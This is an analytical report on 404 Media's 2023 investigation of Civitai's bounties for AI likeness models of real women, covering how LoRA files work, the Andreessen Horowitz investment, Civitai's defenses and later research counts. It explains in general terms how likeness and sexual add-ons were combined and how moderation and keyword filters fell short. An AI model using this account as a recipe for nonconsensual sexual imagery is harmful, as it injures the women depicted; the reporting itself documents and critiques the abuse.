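# 404 Media's November 2023 investigation of Civitai bounties for AI models of real women

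## Civitai, likeness models and how bounties worked

In November 2023, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* that Civitai, a large website for sharing AI image models, had begun letting users offer rewards for models that reproduce the faces of specific people. The targets were celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one private person with no significant public presence online. A day later, 404 Media published *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*, about the venture capital firm that had led the company's $5.1 million funding round. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development listed the case in its public monitor of AI incidents as *AI Platform Civitai Profits from Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn via Bounty System* (2023).

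### The site in 2023

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, founded Civitai in 2022. In an interview with VentureBeat, *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn* (2023), he said a friend had introduced him to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, in August 2022. He found it limited in speed and style, so he turned to the hobbyists around Stable Diffusion, a rival generator that anyone could download and modify. Some of them were training variants of it to draw in a particular style. Others had worked out how to add their own likeness to a model, and Maier made one for each member of his family. Likeness models were therefore part of the hobby before Civitai existed. People shared the files on Reddit and the chat service Discord, and Maier thought there should be one place to browse them.

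The site opened in November 2022 with about 50 models, which by his account was nearly everything hobbyists had made in the previous three months. It had 100,000 users by January and a million by March. When the company announced its funding in November 2023, it reported three million registered members, 10 million monthly visitors and about 7,000 people joining every day, according to the trade-press report *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M*. The staff grew from four in June to fifteen by December.

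These figures come from Civitai, which had reasons to want them in print. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, Goldman explained that a public relations firm had approached her and offered the VentureBeat interview as a chance for the company to share its side. Maier said the site was gaining 500 new models a day in late 2023. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, later collected the records of 231,252 models that users had published between late November 2022 and January 2025, an average of a little under 300 a day. Since that count excludes models that users or moderators had already deleted, Maier's number looks plausible for a busy period.

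Civitai began as a library of model files, but by late 2023 users could also generate pictures on the site by typing a prompt and choosing one of several models. 404 Media later reported that a contractor, OctoML, ran the generator on Amazon's servers. Civitai dated the generator's launch to September 2023, though the trade-press report in November still listed an on-site generator among the features due by the end of the year. Users could also upload example pictures to a training service and get back a custom model after about an hour.

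The library still mattered most for what follows, because people could download its files and use them elsewhere. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, distinguish closed image models, which people can reach only through the developer's website or programming interface, from open ones, which they can download and run on their own computers. The developer of a closed model can filter its output, but people running an open model decide for themselves whether to use a filter. Stable Diffusion and the add-ons that Civitai's members traded were open.

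### What a LoRA is

A base model such as Stable Diffusion can draw a plausible woman on a beach, but not a particular woman who hardly appears in its training pictures. One remedy is full fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the whole model on photographs of her. This changes every number in the model and produces a second model as big as the first.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method, Low-Rank Adaptation. They worked at Microsoft and had language models in mind, but the idea applies to any network built from large matrices, and makers of image models took it up. A neural network does most of its work by multiplication: at each layer it takes a list of numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, *W*. Full fine-tuning rewrites *W*. Hu and colleagues left *W* exactly as it was and added a correction next to it, so that the layer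 computes

*Wx* + *BAx*

in place of *Wx* alone. Here *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, with *r* (the rank) set to some small number. Their product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, which is why one can add it on. But storing it takes only *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers, where *W* takes *dk*.

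If *W* is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 weights. A rank-8 correction needs a *B* of 768 by 8 and an *A* of 8 by 768. Each holds 6,144 numbers, for a total of 12,288, or about 2 percent of the number in *W*.

This saving limits what the correction can do. A rank-8 correction to a 768 by 768 matrix can only combine eight fixed patterns in different proportions. Hu and colleagues guessed that this would rarely matter, because a model that has already learned a great deal needs only a simple change to pick up one new task. Their experiments on several language models supported the guess, with LoRA doing about as well as full fine-tuning and sometimes better. The same reasoning applies to faces, since the base model has already learned about skin, hair, lenses and daylight and only needs to learn one person's features.

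The add-on file is small. For GPT-3, the largest language model that Hu and colleagues tried, it took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A hundred adapted versions therefore fitted into about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would have filled 35 terabytes. Image models are far smaller than GPT-3, but add-ons save space in the same way. Training also takes little computing power because the computer adjusts only the thin matrices, and Hawkins and colleagues judged that consumer-grade machines could do it.

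The file is also reusable. It leaves the base model unchanged, so a user can add the correction, remove it or replace it with another. Once a likeness model exists, anyone with a copy can keep making new pictures of that person, including in settings where the person was never photographed. Wagner and Cetinic see this as the difference between a site like Civitai and an ordinary image-sharing site, where people upload finished pictures. Civitai's members mostly uploaded tools for making pictures. Of the 232,164 items in one of Wagner and Cetinic's counts, 94 percent were add-ons that need a base model to work, and about 4 percent were models that could produce a picture by themselves.

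Finally, users can combine add-ons. Each one is added to the same *W*, so a user can apply two at once, one for a face and one for a pose, a costume or a sexual act. The person who trained the face model may not have intended that or know about it. This makes it hard to judge a likeness model by what its page shows. The file for a LoRA of an actress illustrated with three red-carpet portraits is no different from the file for one that its maker meant for pornography.

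404 Media had documented this use three months before the bounty story, in its August 2023 article *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*. The article traced a supply chain from Reddit communities, where people scraped photographs, through Civitai to popular websites where customers could generate sexual pictures in bulk. Civitai hosted thousands of pornographic models and models of specific real people, and users were combining the two, although the site's rules technically forbade the result. The reporters saw nonconsensual sexual images made this way on Civitai itself, on its Discord server and elsewhere. They spoke to sex workers whose pictures had been used in the models without their consent, and who were terrified of what it would do to their lives. Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told them that the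 problem was the same as when deepfakes first appeared six years earlier, but that the tools had become easier to get and use. He said the threat had therefore moved from people with a large digital footprint to anyone with "even a modest digital footprint", and that money gave people a further incentive to make and distribute the images.

### How a bounty ran

Until the autumn of 2023, users who wanted a model that nobody had made could learn to train it themselves or find someone to do it, and many did the latter. Maier recalled members contacting one another on Discord or the subscription service Patreon to request a particular model and promise a tip. He told VentureBeat that he and his colleagues thought of turning these private deals into a feature as early as December 2022. They called the requests bounties and saw them as a way for people "looking to make a name for themselves" to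 find out what others wanted.

The bounty feature was only about a month old when 404 Media wrote about it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) gives the fullest description of how it worked. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer saved the pages of 4,847 public bounties for the paper, dated from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025.

The person posting a bounty, whom Civitai called the "supporter", gave the request a title and description, set a deadline and chose what kind of thing they wanted. The site offered seven kinds, including finished images, videos, collections of training data and complete models, but most requests were for LoRAs (2,936 of 4,847, or about 61 percent). Supporters also uploaded reference pictures. The title of a request for a likeness model could simply be the person's name. VentureBeat's example of an ordinary bounty was a model for photorealistic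 images of Tom Cruise. Civitai's Real People Policy allowed such models but forbade sexual or suggestive portrayals.

The poster then put up a reward in Buzz, the site's currency. Users earned Buzz through activity on the site, such as completing other people's bounties or reporting content that broke the rules, or bought it at 1,000 Buzz to the US dollar. They could also spend it on generating images on Civitai's servers. VentureBeat compared Buzz to Reddit's karma points, which users also earn through activity, but Reddit does not sell karma. A poster could fund a bounty in minutes with a credit card, or perhaps save up enough Buzz for a small reward without paying anything.

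Once the bounty was open, other users competed for it by building and submitting what the poster had requested. Onlookers could like the bounty, comment on it or track its progress, but Civitai said only the poster could see the entries. According to *AI Platform Has a “Bounties” System for Creating Deepfakes of Regular People*, a news summary of 404 Media's findings, the poster compared the entries and picked the winner, who received the Buzz. Ghosh and colleagues note that a poster could also reward more than one entry. To share the winning model with everyone else, the poster had to publish it on Civitai separately.

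Under the old Discord arrangement, someone who asked an acquaintance for a likeness model usually got just one. A bounty could lead several entrants to each train a model of the same woman, and those who lost presumably still had their files. Because the entries were private, outsiders can't easily tell how often this happened.

Each bounty page was labeled "active" while the bounty was open, "awarded" once the poster had paid out, or "expired" if it ended with no award. When Ghosh and colleagues collected their data, 84.1 percent of the bounties were awarded, 14.4 percent were expired and 1.5 percent were active. These figures cover every kind of request, from anime characters to logos, but exclude any bounties that Civitai had already taken down.

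Ghosh and colleagues found no bounty system on comparable sites such as PixAI and TensorArt, where people could share and remix AI images but not formally commission them. They argue that Civitai's bounties opened model-making to people who lacked the time or skill to do it themselves. To get a likeness model, a poster needed only some photographs of the person and enough Buzz for a reward. The resulting LoRA could be copied and used long after the bounty closed.

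## What 404 Media reported in November 2023

Emanuel Maiberg, a co-founder of 404 Media, reported both November stories. In the first, published on 13 November, he argued that people were using Civitai's bounties to order likeness models of women who had never agreed to them, and that Civitai supplied everything else needed to make pornography with those models. The second story, published a day later, named the company's main investor.

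Only the openings of the two articles are free to read. The opening of the bounty story describes the general pattern, quotes one woman whose likeness a user had requested, and mentions a bounty on a private person. Outlets that summarized the article, including the Japanese news site Gigazine, gave non-subscribers further details, such as a test that the reporters ran on Civitai's image generator. Another summary, Engadget's *Popular AI platform introduces rewards system to encourage deepfakes of real people* (2023), came out on the same day as the original and contains important errors.

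### What people were asking for

Maiberg's evidence for the general pattern was the bounties, which users posted on public pages. Some were for a visual style or a type of composition. Many others were for a celebrity or a social media influencer, and 404 Media wrote that the people requested were "almost exclusively women". Maiberg described such requests as common on the site, so the bounties reflected existing demand.

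The free part of the article says "many" but gives no count or share. Civitai soon offered its own figure, and researchers later produced independent ones. Reading a few weeks of listings shows what kinds of requests exist, but it is a poor way to judge how common each kind is, because a reporter looking for deepfake bounties will remember them better than requests for cartoon characters.

According to Gigazine, only a few of the bounties openly asked for sexual material. This is weak evidence of what the other posters intended, because a poster who asked for sexual pictures of a named actress would have publicly revealed a breach of the Real People Policy. Posters also didn't need to ask, since they could use a plain likeness model to make such pictures later. But a request that doesn't mention sex isn't evidence of a sexual purpose either, and some posters presumably wanted only what they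 asked for.

A bounty usually produced a model file, and the bounty page didn't show what people did with the file afterward. But Engadget's summary said 404 Media had described "the lion's share of these results" as nonconsensual sexual images. Maiberg was more careful in his opening, where he wrote that Civitai "enables the creation of" such images.

### Two women

404 Media spoke to one of the targets, an Instagram influencer named Michele Alves. She said people had been misusing her image for years, but she had never imagined that someone might do this. "I am very afraid of what this can become," she told the site. She did not know what she could do about it, because the internet seemed "like a place out of control", and she was thinking mainly about how it might affect her mentally.

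Alves was talking about what might happen next. Nothing in her statement indicates that anyone had made a sexual picture of her, and the bounty was later removed. But a stranger had already offered a reward for a tool that could put her in any picture, and she found this "beyond hurtful" whatever the tool would be used for. Her case also shows that modest fame gives little protection. An influencer has to publish many photographs of herself, which makes it easy to build an AI model of her, and Alves did not know whom to turn to.

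The second woman was not a public figure. This account of her case comes from Gigazine's summary. A user had posted a bounty for a model of her and supplied reference pictures, which 404 Media's reporters traced to her social media accounts, which had few followers. The poster had described her as his wife, but her Facebook page listed her as single. Other users objected to the bounty, but someone made the model anyway, the poster paid the reward, and the file remained open for others to download. The sample images with it were not sexual.

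The mismatch over the marriage is the weakest part of this evidence, because people leave old information on Facebook for years and some married people never fill in their relationship status. Even if the poster was her husband, his request did not amount to her consent, and a publicly downloadable model is available to many other people.

Some Civitai users saw that something was wrong with this bounty and said so while objecting might still have helped the woman it targeted. Their objections did not protect her, because the transaction needed only a poster and one willing entrant.

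It is also unclear how the file became publicly available. Either someone took the extra step of publishing a model of a woman who was not a public figure, or entries were less private in practice than Civitai said.

404 Media wrote that "at least one" private person had been a target, though Engadget's coverage gave readers the impression that there were several. One case proves that a user could order a model of a woman who was not well known on Civitai, receive it and leave it where strangers could get it, but it cannot show that this happened often. Hany Farid had warned in August that the threat was moving toward people with a small presence online, and this case was a documented example.

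However, the reporters' method would probably miss private people, so "at least one" is best read as a minimum. Anyone can spot a bounty on a famous actress by her name. To establish that a woman is private, a reporter has to identify her from a handful of pictures and perhaps a first name, then check how much of a public presence she has. Until someone did that work, most bounties on private people would look like requests for minor influencers.

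### A forbidden picture from permitted files

The sample images of the private woman complied with the Real People Policy, and as far as anyone could tell from the page, the model did too. This leads to Maiberg's central argument, which he had set out in August and which the bounties made more urgent.

Civitai allowed users to publish both likeness models and models that generate a particular sexual act, pose or body part. A user could combine one of each to make a sexual picture of a real person, even though Civitai's policy prohibited such pictures.

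The pornographic files were popular. 404 Media recorded 64,502 downloads for one whose creator said it was trained entirely on freeze frames of professional adult actresses. Another, trained on public pictures from Reddit, had more than 75,000. Its creator had added a note saying that the model did not violate the terms of service and asking that nobody remove it. The creator was probably right about the likeness rule, but these files also contained the work of real people. A combined picture might take a face from one woman and a body from many others. Alves had not consented to her part in this, and neither had the sex workers 404 Media interviewed in August.

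Civitai's rules did not permit sexual images of public figures. Engadget got this wrong too, telling its readers that they did. Maiberg's complaint was that Civitai had a policy against these images but a product that made them easy to produce. A moderator who applied the rules to every upload without error would still have approved both files.

A defender of the site could argue that the person who combines the two files does the wrong, that people misuse photo editors too, and that likeness models have harmless uses, such as the ones Maier had made of his family. This is a fair reply to the claim that every likeness model will end up being used for pornography, but it is a less convincing defense of bounties. A photo editor doesn't come with a library of sexual components, and its maker doesn't run a market where users can pay someone to supply the missing one. The sexual components were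 already available for free, and bounties made the likenesses much easier to get.

404 Media had already seen images produced through this misuse in August. The reporters could not observe what proportion of likeness models people used this way, because anyone could download the files, run them at home and keep the images private.

According to summaries of the November article, 404 Media's reporters tested Civitai's own generator and obtained a nonconsensual sexual image "in seconds".

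This is the most damaging finding in the bounty story. Civitai could reasonably say that it had no control over what people did on their own computers, but this image was made through its own website, where its systems received both the prompt and the user's choice of models. The company could have refused the request, and its generator produced the image anyway. One success doesn't establish how often such requests went through or whether some safeguard blocked others, but it shows that the written rule was not enough to prevent the site's own service from breaking it.

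404 Media's later article *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes prompts, viewed by its reporters, in which users of the generator tried to make nonconsensual sexual images of real people. The reporters' own test was therefore not an unlikely scenario. The prompts don't show how common such attempts were, and 404 Media's staff did not always distinguish between evidence that abuse happened and evidence of how often. In a thread a month after the bounty story, Jason Koebler wrote that the "vast majority of uses" of Civitai were to create nonconsensual porn. Further down the thread he made the considerably weaker claim that most of the content was porn and "much of it" was nonconsensual. The November evidence consists of examples, so it can't support either claim.

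Koebler also complained in the thread that Civitai had "generally ignored" 404 Media's attempts to report on it. This helps explain why Maiberg relied on pages that users had made public, testimony from people who appeared in them, and trying the product. These methods work well for showing what Civitai allowed, but they reveal little about what its staff knew or intended.

### The investor

Maiberg's second story came from a jobs board on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an early investor in Facebook and Lyft. The board lists vacancies at the firm's portfolio companies, and on 14 November it showed five at Civitai. The firm regularly announces its investments on the same website, but 404 Media found that it had not announced its investment in Civitai.

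Maiberg asked Andreessen Horowitz and Civitai about the investment. Andreessen Horowitz did not respond. A community engagement manager at Civitai replied over Discord that there would be "a press release/announcement shortly", and Civitai published the release minutes after 404 Media had reached out. It confirmed that the company had raised $5.1 million in a seed round led by Andreessen Horowitz. A seed round is usually a startup's first substantial funding from professional investors, and the lead investor is the main one and normally negotiates the terms. The $5.1 million is the total for the round, not the amount Andreessen Horowitz invested.

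Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investors backing AI startup linked to nonconsensual porn* (2023) presents the "rushed-out investment announcement" as funny, and the timing was probably not a coincidence. But companies rarely write and approve a funding release in a few minutes. The manager's reply suggests that Civitai had already prepared one and released it early so that 404 Media would not break the news alone. Maiberg had discovered an investment that neither party had yet made public, but he had not shown that they meant to keep it secret.

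According to Andreessen Horowitz's site, the job listings had been up for more than 30 days, so they were posted before 15 October, the date of the earliest bounty in the collection that Ghosh and colleagues later assembled. If the dates on the board are right, Civitai was probably part of the firm's portfolio before the public could post a bounty. The dates may be wrong, since a job board like this can copy a listing, with its original date, from the company's own careers page. Still, they make it unlikely that the firm invested because of bounties, though they don't show whether anyone at Civitai had told the firm that the feature was coming.

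Pornography on the site would have been much harder to miss. Earlier in 2023, Andreessen Horowitz published an analysis of the 50 most popular generative AI websites. 404 Media mocked it at the time, arguing that the firm had missed or chosen to ignore how far demand for sexual images was driving the market, even though its own list showed this. Engadget's description of Civitai as the seventh most popular platform of its kind probably comes from this ranking. If so, the firm had published a measure of the site's audience before the public knew that it had a stake in the company. This doesn't prove that the partners who approved the deal knew about the likeness models, but it does mean that they were investing in a site their own firm had ranked among the most visited in the field, at a time when anyone who browsed it could find thousands of pornographic models.

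The investor story takes all its evidence about harm from the earlier reporting, and its headline compresses that reporting a good deal by stating that Civitai "profits from" nonconsensual porn. The site's income was connected to the images, since users could spend the Buzz they bought on rewards for likeness models and on running the generator. But not all Buzz was bought, and neither article's opening has a figure for what Civitai took in from either activity. "Makes money from" would have been safer, since a startup can sell a lot of its currency and still lose money.

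Immediately after publishing the investor story, 404 Media's staff recorded a podcast titled *Venture Capitalists a16z Fund Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn*. The title goes a step further. Andreessen Horowitz had funded a general-purpose site for AI images, on which people also made and shared this material. Whether this excuses the firm depends on how central the material was to the site's business and what the firm knew when it invested. Maiberg had asked Andreessen Horowitz for comment before publishing and received no answer.

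## How Civitai and Andreessen Horowitz responded

Andreessen Horowitz did not answer 404 Media. Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, defended the company publicly in an interview with Sharon Goldman, a senior writer at VentureBeat, which published it on 6 December 2023, about three weeks after the bounty story. An unnamed Civitai representative supplied most of the detail about rules and moderation.

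Goldman wrote the next day that she had been tempted to delete the pitch offering "important context and nuance" on content moderation from Civitai's public relations firm. 404 Media later criticized her for accepting an interview the company had offered. Her article is sympathetic, but she did ask Maier why he had not taken an easier route, and the article includes a concession that helps his critics.

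### Hobbyists and percentages

Maier said the vast majority of Civitai's users were LoRA enthusiasts who made fan fiction, anime characters, photorealistic pictures and fashion. He told Goldman that the "bad actors" were "such a small portion" of the site's use and were making the company "an easy target".

He may have been right about the proportion, and 404 Media had no user data that could contradict him. But Civitai reported 10 million visitors a month, so even if only one in a thousand came for sexual pictures of real women, that would be 10,000 people. The hobbyists also overlapped with the people 404 Media was writing about, since whoever trained the model of the private woman was presumably a LoRA enthusiast too.

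Maier also disputed the claim that 60 percent of Civitai's content was "not safe for work", or NSFW. He said the figure came from June 2023, when the company was still testing its image generator internally, and VentureBeat added that it was based on 50,000 images. The company said that by December users were generating 3 million images a day and less than 20 percent of posted content was, by its standards, "PG-13" or above.

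The date is a reasonable objection, since a site can change a great deal in six months of rapid growth. A random sample of 50,000 images would have a margin of error of less than half a percentage point, so the sample size is not a reasonable objection. How the images were selected matters much more, and VentureBeat did not explain that.

Civitai's replacement figure covers only what people posted. Users could generate pictures without posting them, and anyone who had made a forbidden picture of a real woman had good reason not to post it. The 20 percent therefore can't be applied to the 3 million images generated each day, and both percentages could be correct. In Maier's favor, PG-13 is an American film rating that starts well short of pornography, so the explicit share of posted content would have been below 20 percent.

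On 5 December, that same week, Civitai introduced a safety add-on that its generator applied automatically whenever it detected a mature theme or keyword in a prompt. 404 Media found an archived copy of the add-on's page from that evening, when its counter showed more than 1.4 million images, nearly half of a normal day's output by the company's own count. Keyword detection catches many innocent prompts, and the counter may not have been exact, but the number suggests that adult material was more than a minor part of what people made, once unposted images are included.

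Even a perfect measure of adult content would not have settled the dispute over bounties, because a model of a real person falls in the non-adult 80 percent if it is illustrated with clothed portraits, as does a bounty for such a model.

### The parable of the weeds

Other popular image generators, including Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, did not allow adult content. Maier, who grew up Mormon, told Goldman he was "not a huge fan of pornography." He explained his decision to permit it with the Parable of the Weeds from the Gospel of Matthew, in which servants want to pull the weeds out of a field. The owner tells them to let the weeds and wheat grow together until the harvest, because pulling the weeds would uproot the wheat too.

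Maier argued that demand for pornography had improved image generation, because people who wanted it had a strong motive to fix Stable Diffusion's poor rendering of anatomy. He said other hobbyists merged the improved models with their own, which produced better faces and anime characters. He also argued that anatomical concepts overlap inside a model, so one that had not properly learned to draw penises would also draw strange fingers. His example was Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, which removed a great deal of material after a backlash over nudity in its training data. It then trained a new model from scratch, which Maier said "could not render good looking people".

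This argument has some merit, because a neural network uses the same weights for many subjects, so removing one kind of picture from its training can make it worse at others. But Stability AI's model is only one case, and the company may have changed other things at the same time. Maier also feared that a ban would hamper the community too early, which is believable. When users briefly could not generate explicit images that December, one complained that adult content had "made Civitai unique".

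But this argument is about anatomy, and Goldman had also asked him about deepfakes. An image generator can learn to draw hands without a model of Michele Alves's face. Civitai could have kept every pornographic add-on and refused likeness models of people who had not agreed to them. Its users would then have lacked one of the two files needed for the combination that 404 Media had described. Some requests for these models would have been easy to spot, because a bounty's title could be just the target's name. The company eventually banned models of real people, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported in 2025.

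### Public requests and private entries

Maier defended bounties by saying that members were already arranging such deals in private, and that public requests showed model makers what people wanted. He did not mention that public requests are also easier to police. Civitai's staff could read every bounty on their own site, but had no practical way to watch every conversation on Discord or Patreon. Some users who read the bounty for the private woman objected to it.

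That advantage depends on someone acting on the information in the requests. Civitai, like the model makers, could see from the list what people wanted, and in the first month many requests were for the likenesses of women. Civitai answered that its rules and moderation would prevent misuse of the resulting models.

Civitai first said that only the poster could see the entries to a bounty. This limits how far a model spreads but does not protect the target from the poster. A man who requests a model of a former girlfriend or a colleague is the person she has most reason to worry about, and the system delivers the file to him. The representative did not describe any check on entries at this stage.

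Checks began when a bounty's poster wanted to publish the winning model on Civitai. The poster had to supply at least three sample images, which went through the same filters and review as everything else on the site. AI systems scanned and tagged each upload to identify what it showed and which models the user had made it with. If the systems detected both a model of a real person and suggestive or mature content, a human moderator reviewed the upload before it became visible.

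The standard for that review was the Real People Policy: "Portraying real people in any mature or suggestive context is strictly prohibited." The rule covered far more than explicit pornography, but it governed portrayals, and the samples were the only portrayals a moderator would see. The person publishing a likeness model chose those samples, and three ordinary portraits would never trigger the second condition for human review, whatever the publisher planned to do with the model.

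The first condition also had a weakness. A scanner can recognize a model of a famous actress, or one that its maker has labeled as a real person, but a model of an unknown woman uploaded under a first name or an invented name looks much like a model of a fictional character. The representative did not explain how the system would tell the two apart.

Maier said half of his fifteen employees, or seven or eight people, worked on moderation. The site was receiving 500 new models a day, so software and users had to do most of the moderation. Users earned Buzz for reporting violations.

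### What Civitai could and could not control

The representative conceded that Civitai could not control what happened to a model after someone downloaded it or moved it to another platform. A person could take a Tom Cruise model from the site, install it in a generator with fewer filters and make explicit pictures. But the representative said such content "cannot be created or posted while utilizing the Civitai platform".

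The second half of that statement was wrong, because 404 Media had already made a nonconsensual sexual image with Civitai's own generator in November. On 5 December, the day before VentureBeat published the interview, Civitai added a filter to block prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. This would not protect women who weren't famous. When 404 Media tested the filter two days later, it blocked "Taylor Swift nude" and "Miley Cyrus nude", but the generator still produced nonconsensual sexual images of other celebrities.

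The first half was true, and it is the most important admission in the interview. Civitai mainly distributed files for people to download, so a rule that applied only to pictures on its site could not control much of what people did with those files. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied how sites that host AI models handle this problem. They argue that a model can do more damage than a single harmful picture because people can use it to produce such pictures quickly and cheaply. They also acknowledge that models are hard to moderate even for a company acting in good faith, since the same file has good and bad uses and neither platform law nor AI law gave hosts clear guidance.

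But a host does have control before the download. Gorwa and Veale describe how Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, dealt with GPT-4chan in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, had trained this text model on more than 130 million posts from a hateful message board and used it to post over 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed removing the online demonstration but keeping the file available with stronger warnings. The staff eventually blocked access altogether, which prevented new downloads but could not recall existing copies. One user objected that "a model is a tool", a defense that applies to likeness models too.

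GPT-4chan was an easier case than most likeness models because its maker had already demonstrated the misuse. A host that waits for such a demonstration will usually be too late to protect the person in the photographs. Civitai could have asked whether that person had agreed to the model, without having to predict what each poster would do with it.

### Removal on request

Civitai relied on people to request the removal of images of their likeness. Maier said anyone could do so, but people rarely did. He gave Alves as an example. Civitai had removed the bounty on her after seeing in the coverage that she was concerned, although it "never actually heard" from her, in VentureBeat's words. He said the company tried to make the option to request removal "as obvious as possible".

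Civitai deserves some credit for acting without waiting for a formal complaint. But Alves had told 404 Media that she didn't know what measures she could take. The company acted because a journalist had published her fears, and few targets of a bounty will have that kind of help.

Removal on request works only for someone who knows that a bounty exists, and Maier described no system for notifying the people named or pictured in one. A private individual who had never heard of Civitai would have had almost no chance of finding the site, and then a request that might not use her full name, before the winner delivered the file. Taking down the page after that would not delete the model from the poster's computer or the other entrants' computers.

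The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that few people objected. Maier made a similar observation about artists, who could report that a model had been trained on their work. Civitai would then contact the model's creator and ask them to remove it, which it had done "maybe five or six times". Someone whose face a stranger has copied for private use may never find out, whereas an artist's followers may recognize the artist's style and tell them.

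Maier said Civitai was also working on a way for people to "claim their likeness" and "own who they are when it's generated by AI". He gave no details. Such a register would spare people from tracking down each model separately, but if it covered only those who signed up, it would leave out anyone who didn't know they needed to.

### The break with OctoML

The interview appeared during a worse crisis. On 5 December, 404 Media published the investigation discussed in its podcast *a16z Funded AI Platform Generated Images*, which drew on internal Slack chats at OctoML, the contractor behind Civitai's generator. The chats included a warning that one model was producing content that "could be categorized as child pornography". That model was the third most downloaded on Civitai and was labelled "pretty SFW", according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual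 Nude Pictures* (2023). Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reported that OctoML had also known about nonconsensual images of real people. Also on 5 December, Civitai introduced a safety add-on meant to keep children out of sexual images. OctoML then blocked all explicit images and, on 9 December, ended the partnership. Civitai declined to comment to 404 Media, but it urged users to complain to OctoML and told them it had found a possible replacement, so that NSFW generation "could be back as soon as tomorrow".

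## What later evidence shows on the disputed points

In 2023, 404 Media's evidence consisted of examples and Civitai's of percentages, and neither could check the other's. Three academic teams have since collected the site's public records in bulk, and their counts settle some of the disputed points.

### How many bounties asked for real people

Ghosh and colleagues counted deepfake bounties among the 4,847 they had saved from October 2023 to January 2025. They first sorted the bounties by explicitness, using Civitai's ratings of the example pictures that posters had uploaded. The ratings are PG, PG-13, R, X and XXX, and the researchers classed a bounty as adult if any of its pictures was rated R or above. Adult bounties made up 43 percent of the total.

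The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to look for real people in the 2,752 remaining bounties. It classified them by title, description and pictures, with instructions to check for a real person before anything else. It flagged 315, and a human reviewer rejected 16. For the adult group, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 only the titles and descriptions, because GPT models do not process very explicit pictures. It flagged 31, and the reviewer rejected seven. That left 323 deepfake bounties (299 "safe" and 24 adult), or about 7 percent of all bounties.

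This count is probably too low. The reviewer checked the bounties that GPT-4.1 had flagged, but not the thousands it hadn't. Its labels agreed well with a human annotator's on a sample of 150 safe bounties, but no one ran the same test on the adult group. There, the pictures were hidden from GPT-4.1, so it would have missed a bounty that showed a recognizable actress in explicit pictures but didn't name her in the text. The search found real people in about 11 percent of the safe bounties and about 1 percent of the adult ones. Some of that gap must be real, since posters had reason to avoid breaking the rules openly, but some of it is probably due to the hidden pictures. The count also leaves out bounties Civitai had already taken down, such as the one on Michele Alves. Still, the count would have to have missed a great many deepfake bounties for them to be the main use of the feature.

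Maier was right that most bounties were not for deepfakes. Fictional characters made up 30 percent. 404 Media was largely right about the targets, though "almost exclusively women" is a slight exaggeration. Of the 323 deepfake bounties, 290 (90 percent) were for women, 32 were for men and one was for a non-binary person. Most of the targets were actors and actresses, with smaller numbers of influencers, adult performers, artists and models. Over the whole period, about five new deepfake bounties appeared each week. They may have been more common in the first month, when Maiberg was reading the listings, but the study tracks only the share of bounties for adult content over time.

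The count of 24 adult bounties does not show how many posters wanted sexual pictures. The study classified bounties as "safe" by the example pictures attached to the request, not by how anyone later used the model. Because GPT-4.1 looked for a real person first, a bounty with clothed pictures and a written request for nudes would apparently have stayed in the safe group. Ghosh and colleagues add that entrants could submit adult material that nobody had requested.

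MIT Technology Review reported in January 2026 that these bounties paid between 50 cents and $5. Most bounties ended in an award, so somebody was usually willing to do the work for that amount, but money is a poor explanation of why. Tips were also small. Hawkins and colleagues found that Civitai's celebrity models had collected almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or roughly $1,500, which is about four cents for each of the 34,439 models. Hany Farid had worried in 2023 that money would give people a further reason to make such images, but on this evidence most makers were probably working for practice, reputation or their own use. The low price is worse for the targets, because almost anyone could afford it.

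Demand for deepfakes extended beyond a small group of users. The most active fifth of posters were responsible for 56 percent of the deepfake bounties, compared with 53 percent of the safe ones and 49 percent of the adult ones. Hawkins and colleagues also counted 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a celebrity model. Half had uploaded only one, but a single account had uploaded 975. The researchers suggest that platforms could slow the supply of these models by banning the most active makers.

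### Real people in the library

Bounties were one source of likeness models, but Civitai's library held a larger share of them. Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of all 34,439 Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Wagner and Cetinic instead used a "person of interest" field in Civitai's own data and found 33,804 add-ons, or 15 percent of all the add-ons in their collection. The two methods could easily have produced different totals, so it is reassuring that they are close.

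Users had downloaded the celebrity models 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. To compare this with other uses, Hawkins and colleagues examined 10,191 Civitai LoRAs that had "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and at least 250 downloads each. They judged from each LoRA's name and description whether it was for a real person. About 18 percent were, and these accounted for about 12 percent of the downloads. The share was much higher for Flux, an open base model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. By that December, 44 percent of the new Flux LoRAs in the sample were of real people.

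Women were the subjects of 96 percent of the likeness models the team labeled across Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai, models of women received 98 percent of the downloads.

These numbers are sizable, though well short of a majority. Half of the models in Wagner and Cetinic's collection were tagged "character" and a third were tagged "anime", which fits Maier's picture of his users. When he called the bad actors "such a small portion", he was talking about people, whom nobody outside the company can count, but likeness models were one of the main things his site distributed.

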